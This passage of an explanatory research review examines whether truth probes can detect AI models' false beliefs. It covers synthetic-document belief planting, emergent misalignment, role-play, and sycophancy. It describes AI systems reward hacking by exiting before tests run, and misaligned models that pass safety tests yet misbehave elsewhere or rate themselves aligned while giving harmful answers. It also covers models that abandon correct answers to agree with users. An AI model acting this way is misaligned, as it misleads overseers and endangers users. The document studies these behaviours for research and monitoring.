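*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, gives probe scores for the cake claim in two smaller Llama 3 models. After training on the synthetic documents, the average probability that the claim was true rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Despite this large increase, a monitor that counts only scores above 0.5 as beliefs would still classify the larger model as not believing the claim.

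Such scores are not exact degrees of belief. Even before any training, the probe on the smaller model gave 0.94 to the invented claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. Planting falsehoods also made the scores separate true from false statements less sharply in general. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake documents, and to 0.67 after training on documents claiming that arithmetic results depend on location. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a smaller gap does not reliably show that a model has picked up false beliefs. The comparison used only 40 statements.

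### Probes trained to find the planted falsehoods

A standard probe may miss a difference that a more specialised one would find. Slocum and colleagues therefore planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 subjects with nothing planted about them. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. This time they labelled the planted falsehoods as false in the training data. To succeed, the probe had to find a direction that classifies planted falsehoods as false and real truths as true, even on a subject left out of its training.

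These "adversarial" probes identified most of the planted falsehoods. Among the facts planted through documents, they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it.

A probe can separate two groups of statements by any consistent difference between them, and training on synthetic documents creates several, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model secretly knew the detected claims were false. The researchers planted the true facts partly to stop the probe from recognising synthetic training instead of falsehood. When they left these facts out, the probe detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, which suggests that the training itself leaves a trace that the probe can detect.

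Slocum and colleagues also examined what information an adversarial probe used. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some of the features respond to conspiracy theories and to false statements about geography, which fits the idea that the model partly disbelieved the claims. Others respond to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly recognise the planted claims by how surprising the documents made them sound. That would not show disbelief, since people can remember being surprised by a fact they fully believe.

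*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes experiments on the cake claim and four other planted facts. Using fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, made the activations less biased towards the planted subject, but it also affected how far the models accepted the false facts. Slocum and colleagues found that when they trained a model on synthetic documents alone, its activations carried information about the planted subject even while it processed unrelated web pages. This is a further reason for caution, because a strong bias towards cakes could make statements about cakes easy for a probe to pick out, whatever the model believed about oven temperatures.

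The missed events from after the cutoff are easier to explain because the original training data contained nothing about them, so the model had no contrary information for any probe, however good, to find. A more complex probe might have caught some of the earlier events, because the experiment only tested whether a straight-line division could separate them.

### The two medicines again

A probe that tracks what a model believes can't detect by itself that a belief is false. If the assistant has learned from outdated leaflets that the two medicines are safe together, a standard truth probe would probably score that claim as true. Someone who took the name "truth probe" literally might even treat the score as confirmation.

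A probe trained on known false beliefs could do a little more, because the adversarial probes detected planted falsehoods on subjects outside their training data when the claims conflicted with much of what the model had learned elsewhere. Such a probe might therefore detect an assistant's absurd belief about medicine, but a pharmacist would notice an absurd claim without it.

The mistake about the two medicines is probably more like the claims that escaped detection, because it is plausible and the assistant may never have read anything that contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues found that planting worked better the more probable the original model had considered the false answer, so the errors that a model acquires most easily may also be the hardest for a probe to detect. Old leaflets also don't describe their advice as surprising, so they lack one of the signals the adversarial probe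 seems to have used. The experiment contained only planted falsehoods, so it doesn't show how often such a probe would catch a mistake that a model had picked up in ordinary training.

### Planted values

Slocum and colleagues studied isolated factual beliefs, and they list normative beliefs (beliefs about what is good or acceptable) among those they did not cover. Their results therefore apply to an assistant that doesn't know about the bleeding, but may not apply to one that expects the bleeding and thinks it acceptable.

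Later work suggests that training can shift values as well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted most on questions close in meaning to the training data, but the training also affected a separate task that measures gender bias.

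The closest counterpart to the cake experiment is in *Shallow Beliefs* by Jose and Stastny (2026), who planted the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by making a program exit before the checks on it have run. About 56,000 synthetic documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair the flaws. The belief is partly a factual claim about what reward hacking leads to and partly a judgment that it is acceptable.

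Llama 3.3 70B appeared to genuinely hold the belief on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the belief when asked, applied it in related tasks, and defended it in debates. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably than the original model did.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. Earlier research had found that a model that learns to cheat in this way can become harmful much more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment, but that a training prompt describing the cheating as acceptable largely prevents this. The planted belief did not give the same protection, though it should have if the model already believed that cheating was acceptable. Averaged across several tests of harmful behaviour, the models with the planted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to cheat, compared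 with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents.

The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. It therefore seems easier to plant a new association than to override an old one. The study concerns one belief in one model, but it shows that a planted value can pass the behavioural tests of belief depth and still not have the expected effect.

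This makes it harder to test a probe fairly on evaluative errors, because researchers would first need a model they could be confident holds the mistaken value. Jose and Stastny's belief tests all rely on what the model writes, so they don't show whether a truth probe would score "reward hacking is acceptable" as true, or whether its score on such a sentence would mean anything.

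## Role-play, harmful training and changed beliefs

When researchers plant a false belief in a model, they know which claim to test, but models also make false or harmful claims that nobody planted. Sometimes they do so because they are playing a character. A model asked to answer as a Victorian doctor may recommend mercury, then give sound medical advice as soon as the role-play ends. Training can also make a model produce harmful claims without being asked to play a character, and it is less clear whether such a model still represents those claims as false. A method that looks for hidden knowledge can help only if the model still represents them that way.

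### Emergent misalignment

The best-known training effect of this sort is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2026. When they trained models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and wrong answers to trivia questions.

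*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses one explanation for why training a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it act maliciously on unrelated subjects. The model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and later training favours one of them. A malicious assistant would be more likely than a helpful one to write flawed code, so training on such code makes a malicious character more likely on every subject. This explanation doesn't settle whether the model is only playing the character or has also come to represent the character's claims as true.

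### Historical characters and their mistakes

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared emergent misalignment with ordinary role-play. They chose 15 historical characters: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One that Darwin would probably have believed is that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. Both sets are false, so if a model treats them differently, the character is the likely reason.

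They used four methods to make a model adopt a character:

- a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that describes the character
- up to 32 questions and answers with biographical details, which never name the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- "open character training", in which the model learns to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains on self-descriptions written in character.

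Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time with fine-tuning, and only about half the time with the biographical details. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

They then used a linear truth probe, trained on the simple statements of Marks and Tegmark, to score the false claims. Fine-tuning can change the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, so they retrained the probe on each altered model. To compare models, they put the scores on a common scale:

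z = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Here s is the probe's score for a statement, and m_false and m_true are the same model's average scores for ordinary false and true statements. z is therefore 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The shift for a false claim is its z after training minus its z before.

The researchers also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' belief-depth tests. They wrote the false claim into the conversation as if the model had already said it. Then they either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depends on it.

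Fine-tuning on a character barely changed what Llama represented as true. Scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.05 to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the character would also have accepted. The model reasoned from the false claims 35% of the time and defended them 14% of the time when challenged. It defended true claims 65% of the time, so it was not simply giving in whenever it was challenged. It often withdrew a false claim, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, while staying in character.

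The emergently misaligned model was quite different. It had been trained only on medical advice, but its largest shift, averaging +0.28, was on statements that deny historical atrocities such as the Holocaust or praise the leaders responsible for them. It defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, while the original model had defended at most 3% of the false claims on any subject. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a character leads the model to adopt a role it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world.

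Open character training fell in between. These models defended their character's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, much like the misaligned model. At the layer used for the comparison with emergent misalignment, the character's false beliefs moved 0.20 further towards "true" than falsehoods the character would have rejected, compared with −0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning. The models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama. The effect on the probe was weaker in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. So a model can play a character shallowly or deeply, and its behaviour when challenged doesn't reliably show how far its representation of truth has moved.

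### Has the misaligned model changed its mind?

The shift of +0.28 is the best evidence that harmful training can change what a model represents as true, and several checks support it. The truth direction did rotate, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the old and new directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. But when the researchers scored the altered model with the original probe, the shift on atrocity denial rose from +0.29 to +0.48, so retraining the probe did not create it. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference in behaviour either. The misaligned models defended false claims between 33% and 49% of the time, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained on as many examples of one character, Ada Lovelace. A model trained on insecure code also showed its largest shift on atrocity denial.

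The behavioural results are harder to interpret. The 56% and 82% figures cover all 13 categories of statement, including harmless controls such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. The misaligned model also defended these controls at high rates, although the probe's scores for them barely changed. It defended true statements only 35% of the time, less often than false ones. A model playing an unreliable assistant might do the same, defending false statements because they are false. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model believes the particular claims about atrocities.

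Within categories, the misaligned model's probe scores also did not predict which statements it would defend. For the historical characters, the model was somewhat more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores (a correlation of 0.21). Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, and harmful training could make atrocity denial a more expected response without making the model believe it.

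The evidence for changed values is weaker still. In Llama, probe scores rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 for claims that violence or crime is acceptable, and by about 0.12 for some cynical claims about friendship and kindness. In Qwen 2.5 14B, scores for claims endorsing crime rose by 0.21, but scores for ordinary factual falsehoods also rose by about 0.1. The probe was trained on facts about cities and translations, so a small shift on a moral claim might mean that the model's values have hardly changed, or that the probe doesn't detect them.

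### Whose belief a probe reads

When a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, a probe might reasonably label the statement true for the flat-earther or false for the assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues want a detector to judge statements by the default assistant's beliefs. They count any statement that contradicts those beliefs as a lie, even if it fits the character, because users see the same false content either way.

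The study collected 8,916 responses from three models, using 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are from the real world (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*), and five from history (such as a Ptolemaic astronomer). Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. The models answered every question once in character and once as a helpful assistant.

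The researchers tested eight earlier probes, and most did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. Several probes then did worse than chance, tending to score the character's false answer as more honest than the true one.

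To find out why, they looked at three properties that usually accompany truth and built a test to separate each one from it.

A model trained to be honest usually assigns a higher likelihood to the true answer than to a false one. In this test, the prompt includes several examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer more likely.

**Persona belief.** The assistant and the active character usually hold the same belief. Here, the prompt introduces a character who holds a false belief, for example "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and who may or may not express it.

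Honest answers usually follow the user's instructions. But in one example, the user asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instructions.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Persona belief test | Compliance test |
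| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Truth probe adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Linear lie probe trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on about 130,000 honest and dishonest responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

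All but one of the earlier probes failed the compliance test, and the remaining one ranked every answer the wrong way round on the persona belief test. Even the probe with by far the most training data scored only 0.032 on compliance, so a large dataset does not help if truth and obedience always coincide in it.

The new probe is an ordinary linear probe trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions that the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. The researchers labelled the answers by whether they were correct, so the probe could not succeed by tracking obedience. Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive because the probe's training data contained no characters. On two Gemma models, its scores with the characters were also at least 0.900.

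Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a related weakness in probes for whether a model senses that someone is testing it. The direction of these probes depended heavily on the wording used to build them.

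These results suggest that the assistant often keeps its ordinary beliefs when prompted to play a role, and that a well-designed probe can detect them. Such a probe would expose the mercury recommendation, but not a mistake that the ordinary assistant also believes, such as the one about the two medicines.

### Readings that flip during a conversation

A model can also drift into a role without a prompt that names one. In Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, researchers at Google DeepMind followed a probe's readings from one turn to the next, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They appended yes-or-no questions to a conversation, filled in both possible answers, and calculated

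margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, and the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means that the probe ranks the correct answers as more factual overall, and a negative one means that the readings have flipped.

In the first experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day", and the model gave two reversed answers. This exchange was enough to flip the probe's readings for unrelated science questions, and the readings of a separate ethics probe flipped too. The researchers suspected that these probes were detecting which answer the model was likely to give, so they trained a more robust factuality probe that included opposite-day conversations among its examples.

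They then replayed two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but it processed the model's lines as if they were its own. The robust probe still ranked the answers to general science questions correctly, but its readings flipped for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A monitor that checked the probe only on general facts would have missed the flip.

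Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role, and two further experiments support this interpretation. In a conversation where two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the readings flipped depending on whose turn it was, which would be unlikely if the model's beliefs had changed lastingly. When the model wrote an openly fictional story about a similar subject, the readings changed much less. The ethics result is less secure, because the researchers showed it only with the opposite-day prompt and not with a more robust probe.

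This makes the label "true" ambiguous even within one conversation. A monitor could ask the model the same question with and without the preceding conversation and compare the readings. A difference would show that the conversation had changed something, but a legitimate correction from the user might also cause one. If the model was already wrong before the conversation, the two readings could agree.

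The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter version, so the problem may grow as models become more capable.

### Does a misaligned model know that it is misaligned?

Someone who suspects harmful training could ask the model about itself or look for signs that it is hiding something, but both approaches require the model to have some knowledge of its own misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat in training. Some of these models looked aligned in safety tests but misbehaved in other settings. Haralambiev quotes their explanation that eliciting latent knowledge may fail to expose such models "because models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment".

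They considered this less concerning, because a model that behaves well in one setting and badly in another has no consistent harmful aim. That is a reason to worry less about deliberate plots, but a patient who uses the model in a setting where it behaves badly could still be harmed. Haralambiev suspects that training a model to justify its behaviour could turn this accidental bad behaviour into consistent beliefs.

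Some misaligned models describe themselves accurately. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then asked each model to rate itself on scales such as good or evil and harmless or harmful. The training raised the average rating from 0.04 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, and further training on correct answers or secure code lowered it to 0.19. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The agreement was weaker in the smaller models, which rated themselves much less harmful after the corrective training although their answers remained fairly harmful.

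Weckauff and colleagues then found models that described themselves wrongly. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when asked each test question ten times, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

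The models were also asked to pick out their own answers from pairs. The one trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model chose its own answer 99% of the time when it was harmful, but tended to choose the other answer when its own was harmless.

The financial model's self-rating doesn't show that it knows what it is, because a model playing a villain would call itself a villain without examining its own behaviour, as Weckauff and colleagues point out. The code model might be sincerely wrong about itself or hiding what it knows, and the experiments don't distinguish the two. Its self-rating did rise on other questions, as did those of the legal and security models (to between 0.28 and 0.41, from 0.04 for the original), so the training had some effect on what these models report.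 Either sincere error or concealment would mislead a monitor that relied on self-reports. Testing what a model does avoids this problem, provided the monitor collects many answers, since all of these models gave harmful answers inconsistently.

### When the truth survives and when it doesn't

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correct knowledge a model retains after it learns to state falsehoods. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but otherwise harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The model gave wrong answers when it wrote them itself, but it still assigned more probability to the correct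 option in multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then trained the model on one false fact at a time, using 12 facts from recent news. They produced two sets of training answers for each. For one, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which it was true, with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, and then used a truth probe to measure

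surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A high value means the model still represents the real fact as true, and a value below zero means the false one has replaced it. With the bare assertions, surviving belief in the real fact correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent stories generally replaced the real fact more fully and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

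Sturgeon and colleagues found the largest shifts towards falsehood in their most misaligned models, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies tested different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the facts they had trained the model on, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims about history unrelated to the medical training. Both effects could occur in one model, though neither study measured them together. The model might represent its training answers as false, adopt the character of an assistant that gives such answers, and then represent other claims typical of that character as truer.

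Methods that look for hidden knowledge should work best on a model that still represents the truth. If the relationship holds more widely, such a model also tends to misbehave on many other subjects, so ordinary testing would often expose it anyway. A model that has fully adopted a falsehood has less hidden knowledge for these methods to find and would give fewer other signs of trouble. For example, an assistant that learned from a consistent set of old leaflets that the two medicines are safe might be reliable on everything else.

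The evidence is limited to short training answers and two families of models, and one of the 12 facts, about Pluto, did not fit the pattern. The pattern may not hold for values, since planting the belief that reward hacking is acceptable did not prevent misalignment in Jose and Stastny's models.

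## Sycophancy: knowing agreement or changed belief

A model can also give up a correct answer just because the user disagrees with it. Suppose the assistant would normally warn that the two medicines can cause bleeding, but it agrees when a patient writes "I think they're safe together" without giving a reason. Researchers call this factual sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines it as a model's shift from the answer it would otherwise give towards a mistaken belief that the user offers without support.

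The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. People rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to rate responses higher when they affirm the user, and so do the models trained to predict those ratings. Training can therefore reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

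An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer, but a sycophantic one gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves. Suppose the assistant gives the combination a 10% chance of being safe, or odds of 1 to 9, and the patient says it is safe. If patients are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, and the assistant should still warn the patient. If the patient quotes a reference guide that is twenty times as likely to call a combination safe when it is as when it isn't, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%, and the assistant has good reason to change its answer. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as an ideal, because these numbers are usually unknown in real conversations and models often depart from the rule.

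When the assistant gives in to the patient's unsupported opinion, it may still believe that the combination is dangerous but say it is safe. This is knowing agreement, and a lie detector could in principle catch it. But the assistant may instead have treated the opinion as strong evidence and changed its belief. Its error would then be sincere, at least for the length of the conversation, and a lie detector that uses only this conversation would find no difference between what the assistant says and what it believes.

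### When the model was never sure

Sometimes a model that agrees with a user has no firm belief to give up. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy strictly, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. It leaves out facts the model doesn't know, because ignorance could also explain agreement on those.

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches and let them answer "uncertain". Adding the user's mistaken belief to the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. But when the models reasoned before answering, 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong answer. In these cases, a lie detector would probably find no belief that contradicts the answer.

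Models change some answers even when the user expresses no opinion. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", compared with 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

### Agreement with true and false claims

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference inside the model between agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one. They used users' claims about simple facts and arithmetic, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and kept only the problems that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Some responses also praised the user, whether or not the claim was correct.

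For each behaviour, they found a direction in the activations by taking the difference between two averages, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with false and with true claims were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07), and in the middle layers they separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise had little in common with either. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour by adding its direction to the activations, with little effect on the others. Stopping a model from flattering users may therefore not stop it from agreeing with their mistakes.

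The separation seems to be evidence of knowing agreement, since a model that had come to believe that 18 − 12 = 5 should represent agreement with true and false claims in the same way. However, the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the researchers may just have found a truth direction. The model also almost never agreed with false claims on these problems unless they altered its activations, so they presumably wrote most of the sycophantic responses themselves. A model may well recognise a false sum that someone else has written into its reply, but that is little evidence of what it believes when a user has changed its answer. But the separation also appeared in longer, less scripted conversations, so it isn't just a product of the simple format.

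### Proving a false theorem

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, tried to rule out the possibility that models believe the false claims they support. They had a language model turn each of 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into a false but plausible theorem, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. When they asked eleven models to prove these theorems, GPT-5 tried to do so in 28.5% of cases and DeepSeek V3.1 in 70.1%.

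Petrov and colleagues then asked Qwen3-4B, which had accepted 55.5% of the false theorems, to prove the negation of each one. It attempted the proof 97.7% of the time. They conclude that the instruction determines what the model tries to prove, and that this is clear evidence of sycophancy.

This result is good evidence that the model follows instructions, but weak evidence that it knew the theorems were false. A student who gets "prove the following" as homework will usually start on a proof without asking whether the statement is true, and would do the same with the opposite statement. The 97.7% also counts attempted disproofs whether or not they were correct, so it doesn't show that Qwen could tell which statement was true. A better test would be to ask the model whether each theorem is true, without telling it to prove either side.

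Other results in the study suggest that models often lacked the relevant knowledge or did not use it. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Most other models showed a similar pattern. But when the researchers told DeepSeek V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it, its rate of accepting false theorems fell by about 34 percentage points. Apparently it could have found many of the flaws but hadn't looked for them. In those cases it was probably neither hiding a belief nor changing one, so a lie detector would not have helped.

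The researchers also edited some conversations so that the model seemed to have proposed the false theorem itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were largely unaffected, but the weaker models accepted even more false theorems than before. A wish to please the user is less likely to explain this result, because the theorem no longer appeared to be the user's idea.

### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

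Shapira and colleagues tested whether it matters that the claim comes from the user. They put multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions the models answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer, either as the user's own belief or as the view of another source, such as a friend, a professor or a textbook. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

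Every type of source led the models to abandon some correct answers. Credible sources such as experts and textbooks did so far more often than the user, and the user did so somewhat more often than a friend with no stated expertise. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had been right more often, for example 90% of the time instead of 20%. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, the models switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's. These results are roughly what we would expect if the models treat claims in the prompt as evidence, although they seem to give the user a little extra weight.

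A model might still agree because the user will read its answer. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong belief changed the answers by a similar amount either way. The models understood who would see the answer, since they answered questions about it correctly and used that information in a points game where the best choice depended on whether the user would see the response.

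This is decent evidence that the models were not deliberately performing for the user, but they may still have agreed out of habit. Approval training could have taught them to agree even when there is no user to please, without changing what they believe. The prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so neither offered a reward for pleasing the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says.

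In a further comparison, the model had initially got half of the questions wrong, and for these the user or source endorsed the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the same suggestions, Opus adopted 27% of them and Sonnet adopted 98%. Opus seems to reject users' suggestions largely because it rarely changes its answer at all, though a test of sycophancy alone would make it look much better than Sonnet.

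A model that rarely changes its mind will also keep its sincere errors. If an assistant wrongly believes that the two medicines are safe and the patient quotes an up-to-date reference guide that contradicts it, the assistant should accept the correction. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts and other simple methods that made models agree less with users also made them accept less from reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the four leading models and 0.90 for two smaller ones.

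### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

To find out whether sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism, the researchers removed weights from the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it gave in to the user. They then estimated how much removing each weight w would suppress those responses:

score(w) = average of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which rises as a response becomes less likely, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Removing a weight changes it by −w, so the product estimates how much the loss would change. The model had several billion weights. The researchers protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

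On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, removing the weights cut the share of answers on which Llama gave in from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's share from 51.3% to 29.4%. Other abilities changed little, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy. The table shows how far a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

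| Claim added to the question | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User endorses the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

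The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right, although the examples used to choose the weights included no claims from reliable sources. In Llama, the effect of a correct claim from a reliable source fell by more than half, while the effect of a user's wrong claim fell by only about a third. When the researchers chose the weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the mechanisms for responding to users and to reliable sources are only partly shared.

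If a model really changes its belief when it accepts a textbook's correction, it is more likely that a sycophantic model does too. That seems plausible, but the experiment measured answers, not beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon a claim they accepted from a prompt once someone challenges it, so any change of belief may be short-lived.

### Looking for the abandoned answer

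If a model knows the right answer and decides to agree anyway, the right answer might show up somewhere in its computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B using the logit lens, a method that turns the activations at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if the model had stopped there. For a question with four options, they measured the preference for option x as

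DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

where l_x is the score for option x, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four scores. The leading option therefore gets 1 and the weakest gets 0.

Without a user's opinion, Llama began to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. When the user endorsed a wrong answer, the model never strongly preferred the correct one at any layer. This supports the view that the user's opinion changes the model's judgment instead of overriding it at the end. But the logit lens only indicates which answer the model is heading towards, so it could have missed knowledge that the model wasn't using.

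The researchers also swapped activations between the two versions of a question, which could create or reduce sycophancy. But in Llama they made the swap at the last layer, where the activations are close to being the answer itself, so the result provides little evidence about belief.

Some of their behavioural results conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues. Across seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, a user who claimed to be an expert had no more influence than one who claimed to be a beginner, and an expert described in the third person had less influence than the user. This conflict may come from the size and age of the models.

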